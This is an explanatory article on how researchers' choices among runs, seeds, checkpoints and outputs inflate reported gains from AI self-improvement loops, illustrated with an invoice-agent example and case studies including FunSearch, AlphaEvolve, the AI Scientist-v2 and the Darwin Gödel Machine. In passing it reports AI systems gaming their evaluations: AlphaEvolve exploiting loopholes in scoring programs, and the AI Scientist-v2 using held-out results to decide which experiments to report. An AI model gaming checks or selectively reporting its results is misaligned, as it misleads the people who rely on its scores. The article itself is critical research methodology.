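# Researcher selection among runs, seeds and outputs in reported self-improvement results

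## How self-improvement loops are run, scored and reported

A *self-improvement loop* is a procedure that repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, scores them and keeps some. The part that changes may be the model's weights, the code around the model, its notes from earlier tasks, or only its instructions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the goal as adaptation from experience with little or no human input.

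Researchers usually report the result as two scores, one from before the loop and one from after. Part of the difference may come from the researchers' choice of which scores to publish rather than from the loop, since they often have several runs, several points within each run, and more than one test to choose from.

### One loop, step by step

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), another survey, divides the cycle into four stages: diagnose what holds the system back, propose changes, evaluate them, and integrate the ones that pass. In an invented example, a company uses an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks, to file invoices under the right account. The agent works from a page of instructions, which it may rewrite. Its developers have set aside 50 invoices whose correct accounts they know. With the original instructions, the agent files 30 of the 50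 correctly, or 60%.

In each round the agent reads its current instructions, looks at a few practice invoices (from outside the 50) that it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instructions. Each new version is a *candidate*, and the current version is the *incumbent*. A program then makes the agent file all 50 invoices under each candidate. Say the four get 28, 33, 31 and 25 right. The second scores highest and beats the incumbent's 30, so it becomes the new incumbent and the program discards the rest. In round two the candidates get 32, 33, 30 and 29. The best of them only ties the incumbent, so the incumbent stays. After twenty rounds the program stops and returns the incumbent, which now files 39 of the 50 correctly, or 78%.

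Real loops can be about this simple. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that wrote four rewrites of their own instruction per round. The models were tested on the same items every time, as in most such systems. Other designs keep several lineages instead of a single current version, or add to a store of notes after every task.

A *run* is one complete execution of a loop or training job. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the invoice loop would produce different candidates and end with a different page. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices; changing it alone gives another equally valid run. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a model or agent from one point in a run, such as the instructions after round 14. The *output* is whatever the loop returns. For the invoice agent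 that is a page of text, but it could be a program, a proof, a paper or a whole new agent.

### Two scores for the same version

The 50 invoices form the *selection set*, the test items used to decide which versions the loop keeps. A version's score on them is its *selection score*. Developers watch this score, and Hu and Tang point out that the score used for selection is also the one a loop's logs show as progress.

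The best of several noisy scores tends to exceed the winner's true performance, an effect called the *winner's curse*. A candidate can do well on 50 particular invoices because its instructions are better, or because it guessed right on two ambiguous ones, each worth two percentage points. The program cannot tell these cases apart, so it keeps both kinds of candidate. The effect grows with the number of candidates tried and the noise in their scores, and the invoice loop has tried eighty candidates over twenty rounds.

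The remedy is a *held-out set* of test items that nobody has used to make any choice. A version's score on them is its *held-out score*. Suppose the developers set aside another 500 invoices, on which the original instructions score 61% and the final ones 69%. The final version's *inflation*, its selection score minus its held-out score, is then 78 minus 69, or 9 points. The *overstatement* is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set, which is 18 minus 8, or 10 points. Inflation and overstatement differ by a point here because the original instructions happened to score one point lower on the 50 invoices than on the 500. The loop improved the agent, but by less than half the gain recorded in its log.

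In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) count tasks as held out only if researchers never used them to select changes, checkpoints or hyperparameters. They reviewed 90 studies whose researchers describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that improvements should make further improvements possible. In 54 of the 90 studies (60%), the researchers tested on held-out tasks. The real share is probably lower, since an AI assistant did the first pass of classifying the studies and the share was only 45% in the random sample that people also classified. In another 14 studies, the researchers tested on tasks that they had also used for selection.

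Held-out scores vary even when the method stays the same. The *noise floor* is the size of the difference produced by changing only the seed or repeating the evaluation. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an untrained copy of a model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, taking one answer to each. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of this came from the way the server processes requests in batches, which no seed controls. Results can vary more when the whole loop is repeated. When Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran the same self-improving web-browsing agent three times, the best and worst runs differed by 10 points on one group of 48 tasks. Someone who saw only the best run could easily have mistaken chance variation for improvement.

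### Where people choose

The invoice program made every choice by a rule that its developers wrote beforehand: score four candidates and keep the top one if it beats the incumbent. This is *loop selection*, in which the loop chooses among candidates by its own stated rule. *Researcher selection* happens outside that rule, when people choose among runs, settings, checkpoints or outputs. A hyperparameter is a setting that people fix before a run, such as the number of candidates per round. A benchmark is a standard collection of test items with a scoring method.

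| Where a person may choose | What the developers might do in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter setting | Try three levels of randomness in how the agent writes candidates, and keep the level that worked best |
| Seed | Start the loop from five seeds at each level, and report the best |
| Run | Set a disappointing run aside as a pilot, or blame a bug that nobody looked for in the good runs |
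| Stopping time | Plan twenty rounds, then go on to thirty because the score is still rising |
| Checkpoint | Go back through the saved versions and report the one with the highest test score |
| Output | Rescue an appealing candidate that the loop discarded; with a loop that writes programs or proofs, show the best few of many |
| Benchmark | Test on invoices from three clients, and report the client with the largest gain |

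Three settings and five seeds make fifteen runs. With twenty checkpoints per run and three sets of invoices, the developers have 900 scores, and they could truthfully report any of them as a score that their loop reached. These scores are far from independent, because neighbouring checkpoints are often the same page of text, but they still give the developers a lot of choice in what to report.

The choice is easier to see in some rows than in others. Selection among seeds is easy to simulate. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of training methods that protect the privacy of data, simulates "seed hacking" by drawing ten runs of a method at random, keeping the best three as the "proposed method", and comparing them with three random runs of the same method as the "baseline". Any advantage therefore comes from the selection.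 Choosing hyperparameters is more defensible, since somebody has to set them, but the problem is uneven effort. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, lists tuning one's favoured algorithm for the best possible result as a source of misleading comparisons.

Choosing a checkpoint can compromise a held-out set. If the developers score all twenty saved versions on the 500 held-out invoices and report the highest score, those invoices have become a second selection set. Chen and colleagues found that in 11 of their 90 studies, the headline result came from the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation benchmark. In 66 of the 90, they found either a single run or no statement of how many there were. A single run may well be the only one the researchers had the resources to do, but it may also be one selected from several, and readers can't tell which from the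 paper.

Choosing when to stop a run can make chance variation look like improvement, even though it seems the most innocent item in the table. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated an experimenter who starts with ten observations per condition, tests for an effect after each additional one, and stops when the result is significant or there are fifty per condition. Although the data contained no real effect, the experimenter got a significant result 22% of the time, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. A developer who watches a fluctuating score and ends the run at a high point is following the same procedure.

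Researchers can select results in good faith, and even with a single attempt. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who carry out only one analysis but would have carried out a different one if the data had come out differently. Analysis choices that depend on the data in this way are called *forking paths*. Suppose the invoice developers notice that the agent fails on foreign-currency invoices, reasonably decide that these are a separate problem, and drop them from the test. They would have kept those invoices if the agent had done well on them. The developers can truthfully say they computed only one result, but the scores influenced which result that was.

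### Why choosing among runs is optimization

The five runs at one setting, which differ only in their seeds, end with selection scores of 78, 74, 76, 72 and 74%, and the developers report the run that reached 78%. In each round, the program made four versions, scored them and kept the top one. The developers have done the same thing by hand with whole runs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that once a search reuses benchmark items, they are no longer only a measuring device but also part of the search. That applies equally when a researcher does the searching.

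Picking the best of several runs also takes more compute. One run of the invoice loop scores eighty candidates on 50 invoices each, for a total of 4,000 filed invoices, so five runs take 20,000. A paper that describes four candidates a round for twenty rounds accounts for only 4,000 of these. It leaves out the other 16,000, even though the best run was chosen by comparing it with the runs that used them.

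Now suppose that the five final versions score 69, 64, 66, 63 and 68% on the held-out invoices, in the same order. The version that the developers picked scores 69, up 8 points from the original 61. Since they chose it by selection score and opened the held-out set only afterwards, the 8 points are a fair estimate of how much this page of instructions helps, and a company that wants to file invoices can use it. But the average run reached 66, a gain of 5. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between which candidate happened to look best and what performance to expect on fresh data if someone reruns the same procedure on the same budget. For the invoice loop, the expected gain from a rerun is about 5 points, and the other 3 came from doing four more runs and having a person compare them.

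A clean held-out set removes the winner's curse from the chosen version's score, but the loop can still get credit for work it did not do. The developers could fix this by writing the choice into the rule, so that the loop runs five seeds and hands over the version with the best selection score. The choice would then count as loop selection, the budget would include all 20,000 invoices, and anyone could repeat the procedure.

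When researchers don't report that they selected among results, readers are unlikely to notice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists pitfalls of AI systems that carry out research, including testing several models and reporting only those with the best test results. A language-model classifier given only the finished paper detected this in 32% of the cases where it had happened. Given the logs and code as well, it detected 67%. It raised false alarms about a quarter of the time either way. Most of the evidence it could use was therefore outside the paper, though even full records were not conclusive.

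### Whose improvement it is

Every loop includes some human contribution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) note in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that people typically design the space of possible solutions, the expert knowledge in the prompts and the method of evaluation, and that the search does not change them. A careful paper describes these choices, so readers can allow for them. Selection among finished runs is harder to allow for because it happens after the process the paper describes.

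It also affects whether the improvement counts as self-improvement. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* contains a five-level scale. A system that proposes changes for humans to validate and apply reaches only level two, "assisted improvement", which counts as a precursor to self-improvement. The invoice program validates its own candidates, so a single run belongs at level three. The project as a whole is harder to place because the developers made the last comparison themselves.

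An early example of this difficulty is EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. The average run is therefore a better starting point for estimating how far a loop will get without a person to pick the winner. For the invoice agent, that average is 5 points, rather than 8 or 18.

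## Deciding whether a claim concerns an output or the loop that produced it

The invoice developers make a claim about an output when they report that the page they picked scored 69% on the held-out invoices, and a claim about the loop when they report that the average run reached 66%. Anyone judging a self-improvement result should work out which kind of claim it is before asking about runs and seeds.

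An output claim has the form "this object exists and has this property". Sometimes anyone can check the property exactly. A program can confirm that no two circles in a packing overlap, and a proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. The claim is then equally well supported whether the loop found the object on its first try or its thousandth, because failed attempts don't change whether the object has the property. The winner's curse doesn't apply either, since it arises from noise in the scores and an exact check has none.

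A loop claim has the form "this procedure produces such objects", so failed runs are part of the result. A paper could report the same record packing whether the loop finds it on every run or once in ten thousand runs. Someone deciding whether to pay for a run needs the *denominator*, the total number of attempts.

Many sentences in papers and press releases can be read as claims about either an output or the loop that produced it, usually because of the word "can". "The system can discover new mathematics" may mean that it did so at least once, in which case the result itself is enough evidence. It may also mean that the system will probably do so again for the next person who runs it, and the result alone provides almost no evidence for that.

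### FunSearch: four runs in 140

FunSearch is a loop in which a language model writes short programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model receives some of the better ones to build on. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The problem asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions along each dimension without any three lying on a line. Lines in this grid wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

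A program can easily check this set without any information about the search. Any two points determine exactly one third point that would complete a line, so the program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

The search was much less dependable than the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the loop on this problem 140 times and published the spread of results. Four runs, or 2.9%, reached 512 points. With so few successes the rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval goes from about 1% to 7%. At 2.9%, someone who copies the set-up and does a single run will almost certainly miss the record. Ten runs would give them a 25% chance of reaching it, and they would need 104 runs for a 95% chance.

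Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that one experiment with two million programs, on a problem related to the cap set problem, cost $800 to $1,400. If a cap set run costs about the same, finding one record set costs $28,000 to $49,000 on average, including failed runs.

The same loop succeeded far more often on other problems. All 15 runs on admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones, improved on the best previous lower bound for how fast cap sets grow with dimension. All ten runs on bin packing, where a rule must put arriving items into as few bins as possible, produced a better rule than the two standard ones. A success rate therefore applies only to a loop on a particular problem, and the 4 in 140 could not have been predicted from the 15 in 15.

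A claim that some part of a loop matters is also a claim about the loop, and a handful of runs rarely settles it. On one hard admissible set, FunSearch found the full-sized set in 2 of 5 runs. A version that showed the model one earlier program at a time, instead of two, found it in 1 of 5, and a version with a single population of programs, instead of several, found it in 0 of 5. Even 2 against 0 is weak evidence, because if two versions were equally good and 2 of their 10 runs succeeded, both successes would come from the same version 44% of the time. The researchers also compared the average size of the sets found, which is better evidence because every run contributes to it.

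### AlphaEvolve: 67 problems, with the failures

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, rewrites whole files of code, whereas FunSearch changed a single function. In its usual mode for mathematics, it evolves search programs, each of which gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems, some solved and some open. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. The researchers set out to report every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly. If they had published only the improvements, each new construction would have been just as valid, but readers would have learned much less about the loop.

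Even with all 67 problems as the denominator, AlphaEvolve's success rate is a guide only to similar problems, not to mathematics in general. AlphaEvolve builds objects, so it can show that a packing of a certain density exists but not that a denser one is impossible. Most of the 67 problems suit it because they amount to finding an extreme example of something. Georgiev and colleagues also found that it sometimes does poorly when the score doesn't improve smoothly, and they think it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new idea.

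The number of problems is also different from the number of runs. For one inequality, the researchers repeated the loop and averaged over 10 to 100 runs, depending on how much parallel computing each run used. More generally, they expect others to be able to reproduce their results given the published information and "enough experiments". To judge a claim about the loop, readers mainly need to know how many experiments are enough. A new construction also doesn't show whether a simpler search would have found it too, which Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested for loops of this type.

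How people pose a problem can matter as much as the number of runs. One of the 67 problems concerns Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q² points, a Nikodym set is one where every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then repeated the experiment but told the system that a set could leave out about q√q points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it matched the known construction.

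The hint revealed only that a better answer existed, not how to find it. The resulting sets are valid with or without the hint, but anyone making a claim about what the loop can find has to state which version of the problem it received. Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it, and that expert advice in the prompt nearly always led to significantly better results. A mathematician deciding what to expect from the system should therefore ask who was operating it.

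Output claims can also be wrong because the check is flawed. Georgiev and colleagues saw the system exploit loopholes in their evaluation programs, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function must be positive everywhere but the program tests it only at certain points. A candidate can then dip below zero between those points and still get a high score. The more candidates the loop tries, the more likely it is to find such a gap, so here a large search does weaken the claim. The solution is to check the finished object with a stricter test than the one that guided the search.

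Some claims about an output can be established only by proof. The finite field Kakeya problem asks for small sets containing a line in every direction, and AlphaEvolve produced recipes for such sets that were meant to work for infinitely many primes. The loop scored the recipes on many large primes, but this could not establish that they work for the rest. In three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof of the formula for a set's size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In four and five dimensions, the researchers checked Deep Think's proofs by hand. If a proof is correct, its result holds no matter how many recipes the loop tried.

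A shared list of problems would make claims about loops easier to compare, because developers could not choose the problems after seeing the results. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) argues for a standard supply of unsolved problems and assembles a set in which deterministic programs check the answers. Developers would still have to report how many attempts they made at each problem.

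### The AI Scientist-v2: one paper out of how many?

The AI Scientist-v2 generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers on the results. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*) submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers then withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

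The researchers had made several choices by then. The system first generated about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme of negative and unexpected results. The researchers changed the prompt to get more applied ideas, and the system generated about twenty more. They picked three of these forty or so ideas. The system ran each idea with several seeds and wrote one complete manuscript per seed. The researchers then read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

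The one-in-three acceptance rate applies to manuscripts that had already passed two rounds of human selection. The rate for unselected manuscripts could be very different. Yamada and colleagues describe "multiple" manuscripts per idea without giving a number, so there were at least six across the three ideas. Five seeds per idea would have produced fifteen. But the success rate would not be one in fifteen either, because some of the unsubmitted manuscripts might also have been accepted. Even for selected manuscripts, three submissions give a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%.

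The researchers describe these choices openly. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce "at least one paper that survives peer review", and they leave how often it can do so to future work. That is an output claim, and the accepted paper supports it. A reader who concludes that the system gets a third of its papers accepted is making a loop claim, which nobody tested.

### EURISKO and AM

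Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules, designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981. A new fleet won under changed rules in 1982. Both wins are facts about the fleets, whether the credit belongs to Lenat or the program. The loop that produced them included Lenat himself, who reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that he went through the runs after about every 12 hours of machine time, weeding out rules that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarding others. Over 1,300 hours, that comes to roughly a hundred rounds of human selection.

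Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone. The split is an estimate, and measuring it would have required runs without the weeding. For EURISKO's work in mathematics, Lenat reported how many new concepts the program considered as well as how many succeeded. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand, of which 200 proved interesting. These included 11 valuable new rules and 7 useful new ways of describing concepts.

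EURISKO's predecessor, AM, generated mathematical concepts and became famous for rediscovering well-known ones. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it to illustrate how AI researchers built impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory in them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success for its interesting and novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. These criticisms concern the loop, so they would apply even if every concept AM produced were excellent mathematics.

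### When keeping the best is a fair method

Making many attempts and keeping the best is often a sensible way to solve a problem. For one of the simpler inequalities in their study, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run AlphaEvolve many times with a small, cheap language model, which cost a few dollars in model fees. This is not cherry-picking, because the repetition is the method and its cost is known.

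Yamada and colleagues defend their own selection by comparing it to a professor reviewing many students' work and deciding what is ready to submit. In the later journal paper on the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger argument that without human filtering, the system would have produced the same papers in the same form, along with others and at a greater total cost. This is correct about the text of the papers, which nobody edited.

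It leaves out the work of finding the good ones, though. A single line of code can pick the largest cap set from 140 runs, but someone has to read a pile of manuscripts to judge which is best. A fully automated scientist would need that skill. If the researchers had submitted everything, they would have passed the job on to the workshop's reviewers. The professor comparison supports the same conclusion, since people normally give a professor some of the credit for what the lab publishes.

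The two accounts also describe the selection differently. Yamada and colleagues say they picked manuscripts for overall coherence and scientific quality. Lu and colleagues list three criteria: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code was correct and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. Software could check some of these three criteria, while judging coherence and scientific quality is close to peer review.

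Selection is legitimate as long as researchers state how many attempts they made and how people sifted them, and count both as part of the method. They can't claim the reliability of a whole batch while counting only the resources used by a single run. FunSearch looks good by this standard. If one run in 35 succeeds, a batch of 140 runs would find a 512-point cap set about 98% of the time.

Human judgement is harder to account for than computing, but researchers can at least report how many outputs people looked at, how many hours those people spent and what they were looking for. A better test would be to submit a randomly chosen manuscript for each idea alongside the one people selected. If reviewers rated both equally well, human selection would have added little and the system would deserve most of the credit.

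### When the quality of an output is a noisy score

No exact check exists for the claim that a paper is good enough to publish. Reviewers disagree, and a loop that produces enough papers will eventually get lenient reviewers for one of them. The number of papers it produced therefore matters, even though the claim is about a single output.

Lu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, that measured how well human reviewers agree. If one decision on each paper is treated as correct, the other reviewers rejected 52% of the papers that deserved acceptance and accepted 17% of those that deserved rejection. Suppose a loop writes only papers that deserve rejection, and each has an independent 17% chance of acceptance. The chance of at least one acceptance would be 43% with three submissions and 98% with twenty. The workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist-v2's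 papers accepted 70% of submissions, so weak papers may have had better odds there.

The accepted paper wasn't necessarily just lucky. Only three papers went to review, and Yamada and colleagues also judged the same one good enough for a workshop, though they judged none good enough for the main conference. Acceptance is some evidence of quality, but a closer look at the work is better evidence. When the team examined the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the data seemed to overlap between the training and test sets, which could make its results unreliable.

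A held-out score also solves this problem. When the output is a paper, that score has to come from new reviewers who played no part in choosing the paper. FunSearch's loop developed its bin packing rules on sets of 5,000 items, and the researchers tested them on held-out sets of 10,000. The excess of bins averaged 0.44% across the ten runs, compared with 3.90% for the better of the two standard rules. Since the average includes every run, it supports a claim about the loop as well as about the rules.

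An automated system can spoil a held-out set without human interference. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* found that The AI Scientist-v2 used held-out performance to decide which experiments to report.

The kind of claim determines which denominator a reader should look for:

| Claim | Example | Denominator it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An object has a property that anyone can check exactly | A cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions | None, if the check is sound |
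| A construction works in infinitely many cases | A formula for Kakeya sets over certain primes | None, but it needs a proof |
| An output scores well on a noisy measure | A paper good enough for a workshop | All outputs compared or submitted, unless there is a fresh score |
| A run of the loop produces such outputs | A record cap set in 4 of 140 runs | All runs started, including abandoned ones |
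| The loop works on a class of problems | AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | All problems tried, the runs on each, and any hints |
| Running the loop many times and keeping the best is a good method | The best of 140 runs | All batches tried, with the full cost and human work of each |

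## Counting the choices behind a published result

To judge a reported self-improvement result, readers need to know how many runs, seeds and outputs the researchers chose it from. Papers seldom give this as a single number, so readers usually have to piece it together from the methods section, appendices, cost estimates and any released logs. The resulting count is a minimum, because some attempts go unrecorded.

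### Tries that leave a record

Tries that produced a score are the easiest to count. They include complete runs, settings, seeds and every version tested in each run, such as those in an *archive*, the store of earlier versions that some loops keep and build on.

It is better to list these counts separately than to multiply them, because a rerun repeats the loop's own selection but not the researchers'.

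When a paper doesn't report the number of runs, other details can put limits on it. A team that spent $50,000 on a loop costing $10,000 a run can't have completed more than five runs. File names in a public code repository may contain run numbers. If researchers chose a threshold "after early tests", they ran tests before settling on the reported setup. A warning in a prompt may also be evidence of an earlier run, because people often add warnings after watching a run go wrong.

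Human repairs also belong in the count. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop whose developers reported about two human repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the loop accepted. Each repair gave someone a chance to decide, after seeing the latest results, whether the loop or the software had caused a failure.

### Choices that leave no score behind

Forking paths are harder to count because nobody calculated the alternatives. Suppose the invoice loop has no effect. The held-out invoices are half domestic and half foreign, and chance alone moves the score on each half up or down by 4 points.

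Before calculating the overall gain, the developers read through the agent's mistakes. If the results look much worse for either the foreign or the domestic invoices, they find a sensible reason to leave that half out. They might say that foreign invoices need exchange rates, or that domestic ones use an outdated form. Then they calculate the gain once, on the remaining invoices.

| Change on domestic invoices | Change on foreign invoices | Gain on all invoices | What the developers report |
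|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | +4 | +4, on all invoices |
| +4 | −4 | 0 | +4, on domestic invoices |
| −4 | +4 | 0 | +4, on foreign invoices |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −4, on all invoices |

The four cases are equally likely. The average gain on all invoices is zero, as it should be for a useless loop, but the average reported gain is 2 points. In every case the developers did a single calculation and have no discarded result to disclose.

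Gelman and Loken argue for this reason that a team can have a multiple-comparisons problem after running only one analysis. Ordinarily the problem arises because someone who makes many comparisons will probably find one that looks good by chance. Here the developers made only one comparison, but they chose it based on the data. Whether a gain of 4 points is surprising depends on how often the whole procedure, including the decision about which invoices to drop, would produce such a gain from a useless loop. This happens one time in four if the developers plan in advance to use all the invoices, and three times in four under the flexible plan.

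Simmons and colleagues simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. No single choice raised the false-positive rate above 13%, but all four together raised it to 61%, compared with a nominal 5%.

People who test self-improvement loops have many similar choices to make. They decide whether a timeout counts as a wrong answer, whether to restart a crashed run, which test items are faulty and what order the tasks come in. The order matters if the agent learns from one task to the next. According to a summary from DAIR.AI's academy, *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* attributes much of the gain reported for agents with memory to the default task order, which acted as an unintended curriculum. Even if nobody picked that order for its results, a gain that shrinks when the tasks are shuffled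 is a weaker finding than it first appeared.

No one can count the choices behind a published result exactly, but a reader can ask whether the researchers made each one before seeing the results. A dated plan is the best evidence that they did. If the researchers release the result for every task, a reader can also recalculate the gain under other reasonable choices to see whether it depends on the ones the researchers made.

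### Loops that nobody wrote up

Selection also happens between projects. Suppose twenty teams each build a different loop, and none of the loops works. Each team runs its loop once and tests the result on a clean held-out set, where chance produces gains and losses with a standard deviation of 4 points. Teams that see a gain of at least 5 points write a paper, and the others move on.

On average, about two of the twenty will publish, and the gains they report will average about 7 points. The teams that publish won't have chosen among runs or adjusted their analysis. The held-out set doesn't protect readers, because the decision to publish depends on the held-out score. This is known as the *file drawer problem*, because unpublished results, like the other eighteen here, are often left in a file drawer.

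Few published studies of self-improvement report failure. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, one reported that its loop had not delivered the intended improvement and six reported mixed results. Twenty-three of the studies claimed a better procedure for making improvements and reported a comparison related to that claim. The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23, although the comparisons tested different things and only seven compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point.

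Either these loops nearly always work or failed ones rarely become papers, and probably both are partly true. The figures can't show how many failures are missing. Chen and colleagues kept studies whose loops failed, but they required every study to claim improvement, which may have excluded some plain failures. They also searched for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and a team whose loop failed has less reason to use that phrase.

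Some failures do get published. The robotics loop that needed many human repairs ran for 123 rounds without completing its target task, although the changes it accepted kept passing their tests. In a test of AIDE², a loop for improving research agents, its developers compared an agent the loop had discovered with one people had designed, using each to make further improvements from the same starting point. After three seeds each, the two arms finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the comparison inconclusive. Readers need more reports like these to estimate how often such loops fail.

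### An inventory of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. It reports that the loop raised the agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The paper gives enough detail for a reader to count most of the choices behind these results.

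A run begins with one agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes this improvement into its code to create a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent. The language models' weights never change.

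| What to count | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs of the loop | 1 | 3 |
| New agents in a run | 80 | 80 |
| New agents that could still edit code | 41 | Not reported |
| Tasks at each stage of testing | 10, then 50 more, then 140 more for the leaders | 10, then 50 |
| How the final agent was chosen | Best score in the archive | Best score in the archive |
| Later test on the rest of the benchmark | None reported | Full benchmark, including the tasks used for selection |
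| Runs of each control | Apparently 1 | Apparently 1 |
| Preliminary runs | Mentioned but not counted | Mentioned but not counted |

#### How far the staged testing helps

On SWE-bench, the program gave an agent another 140 tasks only if it had solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. This limits noise where it matters most, because a lucky score on 60 tasks isn't enough to win.

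The cost figures suggest how many agents were tested on 200 tasks. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, or just under $6 a task. Testing 41 agents on 60 tasks and the other 39 on only the first ten would therefore cost about $16,600. A whole run cost about $22,000, and the remaining $5,400 would pay to extend the test to 200 tasks for at most six agents, even if writing the new agents cost nothing. So the final choice was probably among a handful of agents with 200-task scores.

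Those 200 tasks are still not a held-out set, because the first 60 decided which agents advanced and all 200 counted towards choosing the winner. The model that proposed improvements also worked from failures on benchmark tasks, and it had access to the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code by hand and found no hard-coded solutions, but an agent can fit a particular set of tasks in less obvious ways, such as by acquiring tools that happen to suit the two or three software projects most of the tasks come from.

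#### What happened on the full Polyglot benchmark

A measured gain can shrink when agents are tested on fresh tasks, as it did on Polyglot. The winning agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the loop used for selection, up from 14.0% for the starting agent. On the full benchmark, the winning agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%, so the gain fell from 24 points to 16.5.

Even the lower figure is slightly inflated, because the full benchmark of 225 tasks includes the 50 used for selection. If both agents repeated their earlier results on those 50, they solved about 29% and 14% of the other 175. That is a gain of about 14 points, so roughly 40% of the gain on the selection set would have been overstatement. The improvement is still large, since the agent solved twice as many tasks as before. To their credit, Zhang and colleagues use the full-benchmark scores in their abstract.

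They report no such test for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. At the same price per task, testing the first and last agents on the 300 unused tasks would have cost about $3,500, roughly a sixth of the cost of the run, or somewhat more because the better agents were more expensive to run. The SWE-bench score is probably less inflated than the 50-task Polyglot score because it rests on four times as many tasks, but nobody can tell how much less without the extra test.

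#### Three runs, and which one the paper features

Researchers who run a loop three times could feature the best run. Zhang and colleagues report that three Polyglot runs had a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3%. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and the only three scores that fit both figures are 38%, 42% and 42%. If these runs used the same 50 tasks, the featured run, at 38%, was the lowest of the three, so choosing among them didn't inflate the headline result.

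The three runs are good evidence that the loop reliably reaches about 40% on these tasks. They don't show that the resulting agents would do as well in general, because each score is the highest in its run's archive on the selection set. The winner's curse can inflate all three scores by a similar amount, so they can be consistent but still too high. Only one of the winning agents was evaluated on the full benchmark.

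A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which helps explain why there was only one. Reporting only one run is also normal in the field. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of their 90 studies, and 25% of a comparison group of 20 established works, reported at least two runs of the whole loop with results beyond the development tasks. By that standard, three runs on one benchmark is better than usual.

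Two related systems raise other counting problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's descendants, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to theirs. The tries behind one choice therefore include the tests of a whole family of agents. Hyperagents has one agent that solves tasks and another that makes improvements, and its transfer experiment moved both together. Chen and colleagues did not count this as a clean test of the improver, because a better task solver could have produced the gain.

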